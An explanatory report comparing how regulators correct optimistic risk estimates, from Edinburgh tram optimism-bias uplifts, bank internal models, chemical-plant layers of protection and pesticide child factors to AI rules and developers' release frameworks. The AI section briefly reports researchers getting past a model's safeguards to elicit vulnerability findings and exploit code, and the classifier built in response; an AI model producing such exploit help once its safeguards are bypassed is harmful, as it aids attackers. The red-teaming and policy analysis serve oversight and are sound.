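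Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog, also examined the tram in June 2007. Greenhill, a witness from Audit Scotland, said a government minister had asked for a "high level review" of this and another transport project. Lord Hardie found that tie's project director had withheld two slides showing design delays. He couldn't establish whether tie had also given the auditors false information, because Audit Scotland had destroyed its records after six years, as its policy required.

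Other outsiders did notice that the allowances were too low. Arup had called the justification for the reductions weak, and Transport Scotland said that 12 per cent looked optimistic for a rail-related project. tie answered that its procurement approach gave it a different risk profile, and the low allowance stayed. So better detection wouldn't have been enough unless someone could also insist on a higher figure. Transport Scotland oversaw the government's grant and might have been able to do so, but ministers withdrew it from active involvement in the summer of 2007.

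Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that outside experts don't solve the problem, because they are optimistic too. He thought they help only if they use a method such as reference class forecasting, which leaves less room for optimism. The Edinburgh case only partly supports him, since Arup and Transport Scotland did spot the problem. But the Gateway team fits his argument well. Its members knew a great deal about transport projects but still endorsed a P90 of about 15 per cent, when the published figure for rail was about 70 per cent.

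Lord Hardie wanted experienced consultants to review the risk assessment at every stage of a future light rail project and report to the project's owner as well as its manager. He also proposed a legal duty to disclose relevant facts to reviewers, like the duty people owe to their insurers. He asked Scottish ministers to consider damages, and possibly a criminal offence, for knowingly submitting misleading reports. Such penalties could deter people from altering a spreadsheet, but they would do much less to stop someone from sincerely giving a score of 0.8 that should have been 0.4.

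### Does an overrun show bias?

Other public projects besides Edinburgh have had poor estimates and strong incentives to keep them low. In *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), the National Audit Office, the UK Parliament's spending watchdog, drew on its past work, when the government's major projects were worth £354 billion. It had raised problems with estimates in half of its recent reports on such projects. For example, a scheme to help people who were struggling with their mortgages cost £93,000 per household rescued, against an expected £34,000.

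The National Audit Office concluded that the incentives to be optimistic are very strong and the penalties for it are weak, partly because decision-makers have often moved on before the problems appear. The officials responsible for large defence projects typically changed jobs every two to three years. Warnings from reviewers didn't always help. On FiReControl, a project to replace local fire control rooms with regional ones, reviewers criticised the project board in 2008 and raised concerns again in 2009. The government cancelled the project in December 2010, after wasting at least £482 million.

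But the National Audit Office didn't examine whether any of these projects had reduced an optimism-bias uplift, so its findings are evidence about the motive for gaming reductions, not about how often projects do it. Some of its examples may not involve bias. In one, an arithmetic error led officials to predict that a policy would create 140,000 homes instead of 108,000.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute Flyvbjerg's view that cost overruns show bias or deceit. A single overrun doesn't show either, because half of all projects should exceed an honest P50 estimate. If most projects of a certain type overrun, their estimates were too low on average, but that may be because clients asked for more after the estimate or managers ran the work badly.

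Plenty of evidence from Edinburgh supports an explanation based on management. tie gave its designers the wrong plans for three months and left them without instructions on critical issues, so they stopped work from February to June 2007. The council commented late on the designs, and its departments didn't coordinate their comments. The builder demanded another £12 million just before signing the contract, and later breached it by refusing to start work on Princes Street.

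But growing ambitions can't explain the overrun, because the council ended up with a shorter line than planned. The main construction contract rose 79 per cent, from £238.6 million for the whole route to £427.2 million for the part that reached York Place. Some of the trouble was foreseeable when tie signed the contract, because its senior staff knew that some of the pricing assumptions were false. Bad management probably explains much of the tram's high cost, but not why the estimate allowed so little for bad management, which is common enough to have affected many earlier projects.

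Why past projects overran matters mainly for reductions. If they overran because builders started with unfinished designs, a team with a finished design has a good claim to a smaller uplift. But if promoters understated costs to win approval, a promoter's description of its own precautions is very weak evidence for a reduction. Flyvbjerg and Budzier thought that deliberate understatement explains more, and honest optimism less, as political pressure rises. That suggests being strictest about reductions when a project is politically important and its estimate is close to the funding limit, as Edinburgh's was.

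### Has anyone earned a reduction?

Flyvbjerg accepts that a team could earn a reduction. He told the inquiry that if a team had finished ten projects in a row on budget, it would be a mistake to apply the average overrun to its next project. But he had never come across such a team. Whenever he and his colleagues asked clients whether their project was more or less risky than those in the reference class, the clients said it was neither. He thought this was natural, since the same organisations were using the same methods as before.

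Ten projects may be more than necessary. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported that nine out of ten large infrastructure projects overrun. If luck alone decided which projects stayed within budget, a team would have a 1 in 100 chance of finishing two in a row within budget, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing three. A regulator looking at several hundred teams would still find a few that had succeeded twice by luck, so it would want three or four successes in a row. Large projects take years, and not many teams stay together long enough to finish that many.

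Under Flyvbjerg's rule, a novel approach to procurement would not reduce the uplift until earlier projects had shown that it worked. He and Budzier also advised treating any first-time innovation as an extra risk. This would have prevented tie's mistake, but it also means that the first few teams to adopt a better method get no reduction in their uplift for it.

HM Revenue & Customs expanded online tax returns on time and within budget, which the National Audit Office attributed to good governance, with clear responsibilities and regular board meetings. The Office also observed that organisations which invite outside scrutiny tend to be more successful, though this may be because well-run organisations are more willing to invite it. Neither finding shows that reducing an uplift was justified, because the Office didn't compare outcomes with a reduced uplift.

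To find out whether reductions are generally justified, someone would have to compare the mitigation factors that many teams claimed with what their projects eventually cost. None of the studies of British projects described so far did this, so it is unclear whether projects with high mitigation factors overran less than projects with low ones. The reductions tie claimed were clearly excessive, but without that comparison nobody can say whether tie was unusual or whether other teams also claimed too much and never faced an inquiry.

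The council later built the missing section to Newhaven. The Herald reported that its business case included £50 million for optimism bias. The total estimate was £207.3 million, so the allowance added 32 per cent to the other costs, which included a separate sum for risk. That is close to the 30 to 33 per cent that the Department for Transport now recommends for rail projects in the later stages of approval.

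## What happens in other fields where firms can earn a lower safety correction?

Regulators of banks, chemical plants and pesticides also start from a cautious figure and let firms earn a more favourable one. The best evidence on whether firms deserve it comes from bank lending. Banks estimate the risk of each large loan, so researchers have been able to compare those estimates with whether borrowers defaulted. No such comparison exists for British public projects.

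### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much a bank needs. Under the version Germany introduced in 2007, a bank needs capital worth 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage for risk. In the standard approach, regulators fix that percentage. It is 100 per cent for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating, so a €100 loan requires €8 of capital.

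A bank with an approved internal model can use its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year. If the estimate is 0.38 per cent, the risk weight falls to about 65 per cent and the same loan requires €5.19 of capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes a demanding approval process. A bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined it before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement. The bank then had to check the model every year and adjust it if defaults didn't match the estimates.

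Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a company could have a loan from one bank whose estimate of its risk affected the capital requirement and a loan from another bank whose estimate did not. This let the researchers test the models by comparing the two banks' estimates of the company's chance of defaulting within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the capital requirement.

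Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults. They divided about 238,000 loan records from 2008 to 2012 into four equal groups by reported risk.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with reported risk | Capital per €100 on reported risk | Capital per €100 on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 times as high | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
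| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

In the safest-looking group, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of borrowers defaulted. Using actual default rates for all four groups would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The safest-looking loans accounted for €24.4 billion of that increase. A slightly lower estimate also saves the most capital on these loans, because the official formula is steepest at low levels of risk. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risks for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

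### Did the banks know?

Banks charged higher interest on loans under the internal models than on other loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that they knew these loans were at least as risky, and Behn and colleagues think the banks probably used their discretion to reduce their capital. But the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their old estimates, because the estimate for an existing borrower didn't change significantly when its loan moved to the new system. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

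Part of this could happen even if banks estimate risk honestly. Suppose three banks estimate a company's risk at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, and the truth is 0.4. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and will probably win the business. The official register then records 0.2 per cent. If this happens often, the recorded estimates will be too low even though the banks' estimates are right on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but the high interest rates make them doubt that it explains everything.

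Supervisors had trouble noticing either problem because they didn't see the interest rates and assessed hundreds of models one at a time. If a bank has 200 loans in its safest group and defaults are unrelated, the chance of at least one default in a year is 11 per cent at a risk of 0.06 per cent, and 65 per cent at a risk of 0.53 per cent. A single default would be suspicious but far from proof of the higher risk, and even at that risk, about a third of years would have no defaults.

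The problem seems to extend beyond Germany. *Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018) used data from regulators' 2014 review of European banks and also concluded that banks used internal models to reduce their risk weights. The understatement was largest for domestic loans and for loans to companies and households, where outsiders know least about the borrowers.

*Credit risk in European banks* (Cucinelli, Di Battista and colleagues, 2018) followed 177 banks in 14 western European countries from 2008 to 2015 and found that the share of bad loans rose less at banks with approved internal models. It concluded that the reform had encouraged banks to manage risk better, because a bank had to invest heavily in data, staff and procedures to get its model approved.

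That finding is compatible with understated estimates, because a bank can become better at choosing borrowers and still report too little risk. The approval process may not have caused the improvement, since well-run banks may be more likely to win approval, just as well-run companies may be more likely to complete a project checklist. Cucinelli and colleagues used a statistical correction for this, but they couldn't test whether banks got better the longer they used their models. The German comparison within the same banks is less encouraging, because loans under the internal models had losses at least as high as the other loans, although they required less capital.

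### A multiplier that responds to losses

Supervisors can check models of trading losses much faster. A bank's trading model calculates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* calls a day with a larger loss an exception, and an accurate model should have two or three in 250 trading days. The bank multiplies its model's measure of risk by a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions. The last column shows the result when the model's measure is £100 million, before any other additions.

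| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | £150m |
| 5 | 1.70 | £170m |
| 6 | 1.76 | £176m |
| 7 | 1.83 | £183m |
| 8 | 1.88 | £188m |
| 9 | 1.92 | £192m |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | £200m |

These multipliers roughly offset the understatement that the exceptions imply. If daily results follow a bell curve, the correct threshold for a loss on one day in a hundred is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Seven exceptions in 250 days mean that losses passed the model's threshold on 2.8 per cent of days, which puts that threshold at 1.91 standard deviations, about 82 per cent of the correct figure. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.83 increases capital by 22 per cent, which almost exactly makes up the shortfall (0.82 × 1.22 ≈ 1).

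The scale stops at ten exceptions, so it can't fully correct a large understatement. If a bank's model gives £50 million when the right figure is £100 million, the bank would have about 30 exceptions a year. At the maximum multiplier it would need £100 million of capital, while a bank whose model gave the right figure would need £150 million. Supervisors can therefore forbid a bank from using a bad model. A single trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year automatically has to switch to the standard approach.

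Luck still affects the results. An accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more exceptions in a year. A model whose losses pass the threshold twice as often as they should has about a 44 per cent chance of four or fewer, in which case the bank would avoid any increase in its multiplier that year. The Basel Committee accepts that an accurate model can produce five to nine exceptions, but it generally raises the multiplier anyway. It also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't produce the loss or the forecast, so a bank can't improve its results by losing records.

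### The output floor

The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using internal models, however good the models appear. Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* explains that a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard approaches. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard approaches and £55 billion under its models. The floor raises the £55 billion to £72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank needs £5.8 billion of capital, compared with £8 billion under the standard approaches and £4.4 billion under its models alone.

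The floor would have corrected most of the understatement for the safest-looking German loans if it had applied to them separately. Those loans needed €6.1 of capital per €100 based on their actual defaults, and 72.5 per cent of the standard €8 is €5.8. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank could still understate one group of loans if its other assets kept the total high enough. The floor also treats understated risks and risks that really are low the same way. Once a bank has reached the floor, making its loans safer reduces its capital requirement only if the standard approach also recognises the improvement.

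The Green Book's lower bound is only a target, whereas the output floor would be binding. But governments have been slow to apply the floor in full. In the UK, *PS1/26* (2026) sets out the final rules from the bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The floor applies from 1 January 2027, with a transition until 2030, and the new rules for trading models start in 2028. The PRA had delayed the reforms by a year, partly because it was unclear when other countries would adopt them.

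The European Union is phasing in its floor. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reported that the full floor would raise banks' risk-weighted assets by 8 per cent on average by 2033. By November 2026 the EU had options for weakening it, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest reduction.

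American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. According to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), the largest banks would have to use risk weights set by regulators for their loans instead of their own models. The proposal had no effective date. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that it would still allow models for trading, but without an output floor. Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe’s next chore* that the American decision left the EU with difficult choices about its own floor.

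Even the American proposal would keep a small role for banks' judgement. A bank could use its internal ratings to classify a company as "investment grade", which would give the loan a favourable 65 per cent weight. The rating system would need independent validation at least once a year. Lowering an estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent would no longer save capital by itself, but a bank would still have a strong reason to rate a borderline company as investment grade.

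### Layers of protection in chemical plants

Chemical companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident would happen despite a plant's safeguards. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. A safeguard often earns a fixed credit of a factor of ten, meaning it should fail no more than one time in ten. To earn any credit, a safeguard has to be independent of the other safeguards and of whatever started the problem. It also has to be effective enough to stop the accident, and auditable, so that someone can test it and inspect the records.

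Suppose filling a petrol tank goes wrong once every ten years. An alarm tells an operator to stop the flow, and if that fails, an automatic valve should close. Each layer fails one time in ten, so both fail one time in a hundred. The tank should therefore overflow once every 1,000 years.

Now suppose half of each layer's failures come from its fuel-level sensor, which fails 5 per cent of the time. If the alarm and the valve share one sensor, a single fault disables both. The chance that both layers fail then rises from 1 per cent to about 5.3 per cent, made up of 5 per cent from the sensor and 0.3 per cent from everything else. The risk is worse still if operators also use that sensor to fill the tank, because when its failure causes the overfilling, neither layer can work.

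| Arrangement | Chance that both layers fail | Overflow expected | Further reduction needed to reach once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | 1% | once in 1,000 years | 10 times |
| Shared sensor | 5.3% | once in 190 years | 53 times |
| Shared sensor starts the overfilling | 100% | once in 10 years | 1,000 times |

The last column shows why a company might want to claim that its layers are independent. If its target is once in 10,000 years and the layers are separate, it needs one more ordinary safeguard. If they share a sensor, it would have to buy something far more reliable or redesign the existing system. As with the optimism-bias uplift, the company that does the analysis saves money if the result is favourable. But the fixed credit limits what it can gain by overrating one safeguard, since an excellent alarm and an adequate one may both earn a factor of ten.

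### The analyses after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work, so having two separate devices didn't prevent the overflow. Investigators recommended that similar sites install automatic overfill protection physically and electrically separate from the tank gauges.

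A task group then proposed LOPA as a common method for deciding how reliable each site's protection had to be, and companies had until June 2007 to complete their assessments. According to UKOPA (2008), the UK's association of pipeline operators, regulators checked a sample of these and found some fundamental errors. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, identified several issues in the industry's analyses that needed attention.

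Reviews of these analyses raised concerns about the quality of the data and whether it came from suitable sources. Companies had also been inconsistent about dependencies between the events that could start an overflow and the layers meant to stop it. This is the same kind of mistake as the shared sensor, and companies made it while analysing the type of accident that had just happened at Buncefield. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* later included a long appendix on applying the method to tank overflows.

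Better guidance didn't eliminate the problem across the industry. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol overflow in equipment that captures fuel vapour at storage depots. The overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so it failed when that system did. Fuel escaped and could have caused a fire and explosion.

The reviews show that companies made mistakes in claiming credit, but not how much more often their tanks overflowed as a result. Finding that out from accident records would take a very long time. A tank that really overflows once in 190 years has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a decade without an overflow, compared with 99 per cent for one that overflows once in 1,000 years.

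Testing a single layer is much easier. If a valve fails one time in ten, it has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 tests in a row, so 30 clean tests are good evidence that it deserves its credit. This is an advantage of dividing a very small risk into several modest claims. But separate tests of the alarm and the valve won't reveal a fault that disables both, so someone still has to check the design for shared parts or test the layers together.

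### The tenfold factor for children

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits, known as tolerances, on how much of a pesticide can remain on food. The 1996 Food Quality Protection Act requires "an additional tenfold margin of safety" for infants and children. EPA traces this requirement to a National Academy of Sciences committee, which had recommended considering a factor of up to ten where tests were incomplete or there was a risk of harm to development after birth. The agency can use a different factor only if reliable data support it.

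Suppose animals show no harm from a pesticide at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Regulators usually divide this by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. That gives 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, or 1.5 milligrams a day for a child weighing 15 kilograms. The tenfold child factor lowers this to 0.15 milligrams. If EPA decides that a factor of three is enough, the child's limit is 0.5 milligrams.

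EPA has used less than the full factor in most cases. Watnick and Beaumont reviewed more than 700 tolerance decisions from 2006 to 2024 and found that the agency had applied the tenfold factor in 15 per cent of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children’s Health*. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children’s health safety factor*, reviewed EPA's assessments of 47 pesticides since 2011 and found the full factor in only five. That review excluded organophosphates, a group known for harming the nervous system.

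Naidenko, who worked for the campaigning organisation Environmental Working Group, argued that EPA had largely ignored the law's requirement to protect children. EPA defends its approach in *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances*, arguing that the rest of its calculation often already covers the concern about children. It can start from the dose that harmed young animals instead of adults, and it has other factors for gaps in the data.

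For example, if adult animals tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram but their young tolerate only 2, EPA can start from 2. Dividing by the usual 100 gives 0.02 milligrams. Applying the child factor as well would lower this to 0.002, even though starting from 2 already allows for the young being more sensitive. HM Treasury used the same objection to double counting to justify reducing the optimism-bias uplift. The objection is a good one if the tests looked for the right kinds of harm. If nobody checked whether the young animals had trouble learning, 2 milligrams might not be a safe dose. EPA accepts that the data sometimes leave concerns that the ordinary calculation can't address.

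The 15 per cent figure shows how a cautious default can become the exception once officials can set it aside case by case. It doesn't show who is right, because Congress allowed smaller factors and EPA may have had good data for many of them. To find out whether the reductions were safe, researchers would have to compare them with children's later health. Neither count included this comparison, which would be very difficult because children eat traces of many pesticides and some harms take years to appear.

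A court can make EPA explain why it reduced a safety factor. In 2008 the agency used a threefold factor in part of its assessment of the insecticide dichlorvos, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected. The court rejected that part because EPA hadn't adequately explained its choice. EPA reconsidered and, in *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand*, gave a better explanation but kept the threefold factor.

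### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who sets the credit? | What evidence counts? | Is there a floor? | Can outcomes raise the correction again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models for loans | The bank estimates the risk and a supervisor approves the model | Past defaults and use of the model within the bank | 72.5% of the standard total, where fully in force | Yes, through annual checks, but defaults are slow to reveal errors |
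| Bank models for trading | The bank estimates the risk and the Basel Committee sets the multiplier | Daily losses over 250 trading days | 72.5% of the standard total, but not in the US proposal | Yes, on a published scale |
| Layer of protection analysis | The company, often using standard values | Design, independence and test records | No overall floor, but a limit on the credit for each layer | Only if someone revises the analysis |
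| Child factor for pesticides | EPA | Toxicity studies | The extra factor can disappear, but the usual ones remain | Yes, if new research persuades EPA at a later review |

Giving the decision to a regulator removes the firm's direct incentive to understate risk, but it doesn't guarantee a strict result. EPA saves no money by lowering a safety factor, yet it still reduced the child factor in most cases. It also relies heavily on studies that manufacturers supply. If a regulator gets a detailed argument for each reduction and rarely sees harm from granting one, it may start to grant them more readily, even if no one misleads it.

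The schemes also differ in what a firm has to prove. A German bank could hold less capital by slightly lowering an estimate, and supervisors would have struggled to show that 0.06 per cent was wrong for any one group of loans. A fixed credit of ten leaves less room for this, because a safeguard either qualifies or doesn't. People can still disagree about whether the safeguard is independent, but an engineer can investigate that by tracing the wiring.

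Only the trading multiplier raises the correction by a set amount when results are bad, which is possible because the forecast can be checked against results every trading day. The Green Book has nothing similar, and a project team may get its result only once a decade. Where harm is rare or slow to appear, a floor is more useful because it limits the damage from a bad estimate before anyone discovers the error. But a floor also burdens careful firms every year, while the errors it guards against go unseen, which may be why the output floor has been so hard to keep in place.

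## Do AI rules already correct developers' risk estimates or give credit for safeguards?

No published AI rule raises a developer's risk estimate by a stated factor or specifies how much a proven safeguard should lower it. Some AI regulators and companies, like bank supervisors and EPA, start from a cautious assumption and relax it when they see evidence. But the AI regulators and companies relax it by judgement, and they usually do so by allowing a model's release rather than by changing a numerical risk estimate.

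### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm to health, safety or society from the most advanced systems. Under *Article 51*, officials presume that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

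A common rule of thumb estimates that figure as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion would bring it to 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but *Article 52* requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the arguments fall short, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, and the company can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new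 reasons.

The burden of proof is on the company, as it is for a pesticide maker that wants a smaller child factor. But the result is all or nothing. A company that shows its model is weak for its size escapes the extra duties altogether, while one with a powerful model and excellent misuse filters would probably still have all of them. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidelines, the Commission looks at how far the training exceeded the threshold and at other things that affect the model's capabilities. Filters don't obviously fit that description, though the company could claim that they are among the model's specific characteristics.

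### A safety margin without a number

Safeguards matter more once the extra duties apply. Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, inspect models and order recalls.

Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk and sets its own criteria for what it will accept. It goes ahead only if the risks meet those criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the tests, that the assessment is wrong, or that the safeguards fail or are easy to get around. The Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example of a reason to doubt an assessment.

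That example is very close to the reasoning behind the optimism-bias uplift. A company that took it seriously would compare what it and its competitors had predicted about earlier models with what happened, and widen its margin accordingly. But the Code doesn't include a record of past predictions and outcomes, or a method for using one to set the margin.

The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so the company chooses it. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster, and estimates the chance at 1 in 30,000. Doubling the estimate gives 1 in 15,000, so the company can release the model, but multiplying it by ten gives 1 in 3,000, so it can't. The Code gives no way to choose between these margins. The company also sets the acceptable level of risk, so it could adopt a tenfold margin and cancel it out by accepting ten times as much risk.

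Good evidence should in principle shrink the margin, because a company with thorough tests has less uncertainty. But there is no schedule for reducing the margin and no minimum. The Code is a little more specific about effort. Companies that sign it accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with something simpler. Strong evidence therefore makes a company's assessment less demanding, but it doesn't lower the risk estimate.

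The Code lets a company express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the company need not produce a number to which an uplift could be applied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a sample framework based on the Code, which also calls for "appropriate safety margins" (METR, 2025).

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, and review whether those safeguards are adequate before release. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,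 in a single incident.

Before releasing a new model, these companies publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders took part in it. The state doesn't tell them how to calculate the risk or how low it has to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both the Californian and EU rules. It is separate from the company's main safety policy, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

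SB 53 does address one problem from the Edinburgh tram project, misleading reporting. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and each violation of the Act can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Lord Hardie wanted similar penalties for misleading reports on transport projects. But SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so the ban targets strategic misrepresentation and does little about sincere optimism.

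New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Legislators had originally passed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without setting a numerical threshold for "unreasonable". The governor negotiated amendments that rely on disclosure instead.

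### What did Anthropic have to show?

The US federal government came closest to requiring a company to provide evidence about its safeguards before restrictions on it were lifted. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the section that sets out this process to create a mandatory licence.

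Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government banned access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

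In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had given attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

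On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain partners to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four days later he lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his reason, an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

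Lutnick's letter also listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

It is fairly clear what Anthropic did, but nobody has published the standard it had to meet, such as a minimum blocking rate. The new classifier can't fully explain the approval if the government's own testers also thought highly of the old one. The three conditions are promises about future conduct, the same sort of evidence that led to an unjustified reduction in the Edinburgh tram's optimism-bias uplift. But the Commerce Department, unlike officials using the Green Book's scoring method, can withdraw its approval.

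Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing. Similarly, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts this, argues that developers can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

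According to the think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the think tank's vice president for technology policy, still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. The secret documents may contain a numerical threshold for hacking ability, and could conceivably also contain a correction to developers' estimates. But a developer outside the process can't tell how much its safeguards will count.

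Anthropic acknowledged the lack of an agreed standard and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each way of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find it

A developer would use the score to help decide how urgently to respond. This is a bit like the Basel Committee's rising multiplier for trading models. But the June proposal doesn't link the score to any change in a risk estimate, and the developer would be scoring failures of its own product.

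### How companies decide to release a model

The companies' own policies give safeguards the most explicit role. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model at the "High" level, and at the "Critical" level it must have adequate safeguards during development too. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are needed, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

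On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced its first Critical rating, for its Astra model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI then released Astra to the public. A company can therefore release a model with a very dangerous capability if it judges that it has contained the danger well enough.

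The result depends on the level a company assigns, as it did when the Edinburgh tram's promoters put their project in an easier class. A company that rated a borderline model High instead of Critical would avoid the requirement for safeguards during development. The levels are also unreliable if the policy that defines them is inadequate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

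Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 the company applied a higher level of protection to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed this protection, but it couldn't rule it out. That was a cautious default in the spirit of the Green Book. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clearer example of the same idea. Selected partners got the underlying model with fewer safeguards, while the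 public got it only with strong ones, which allowed Anthropic to reach a much larger market.

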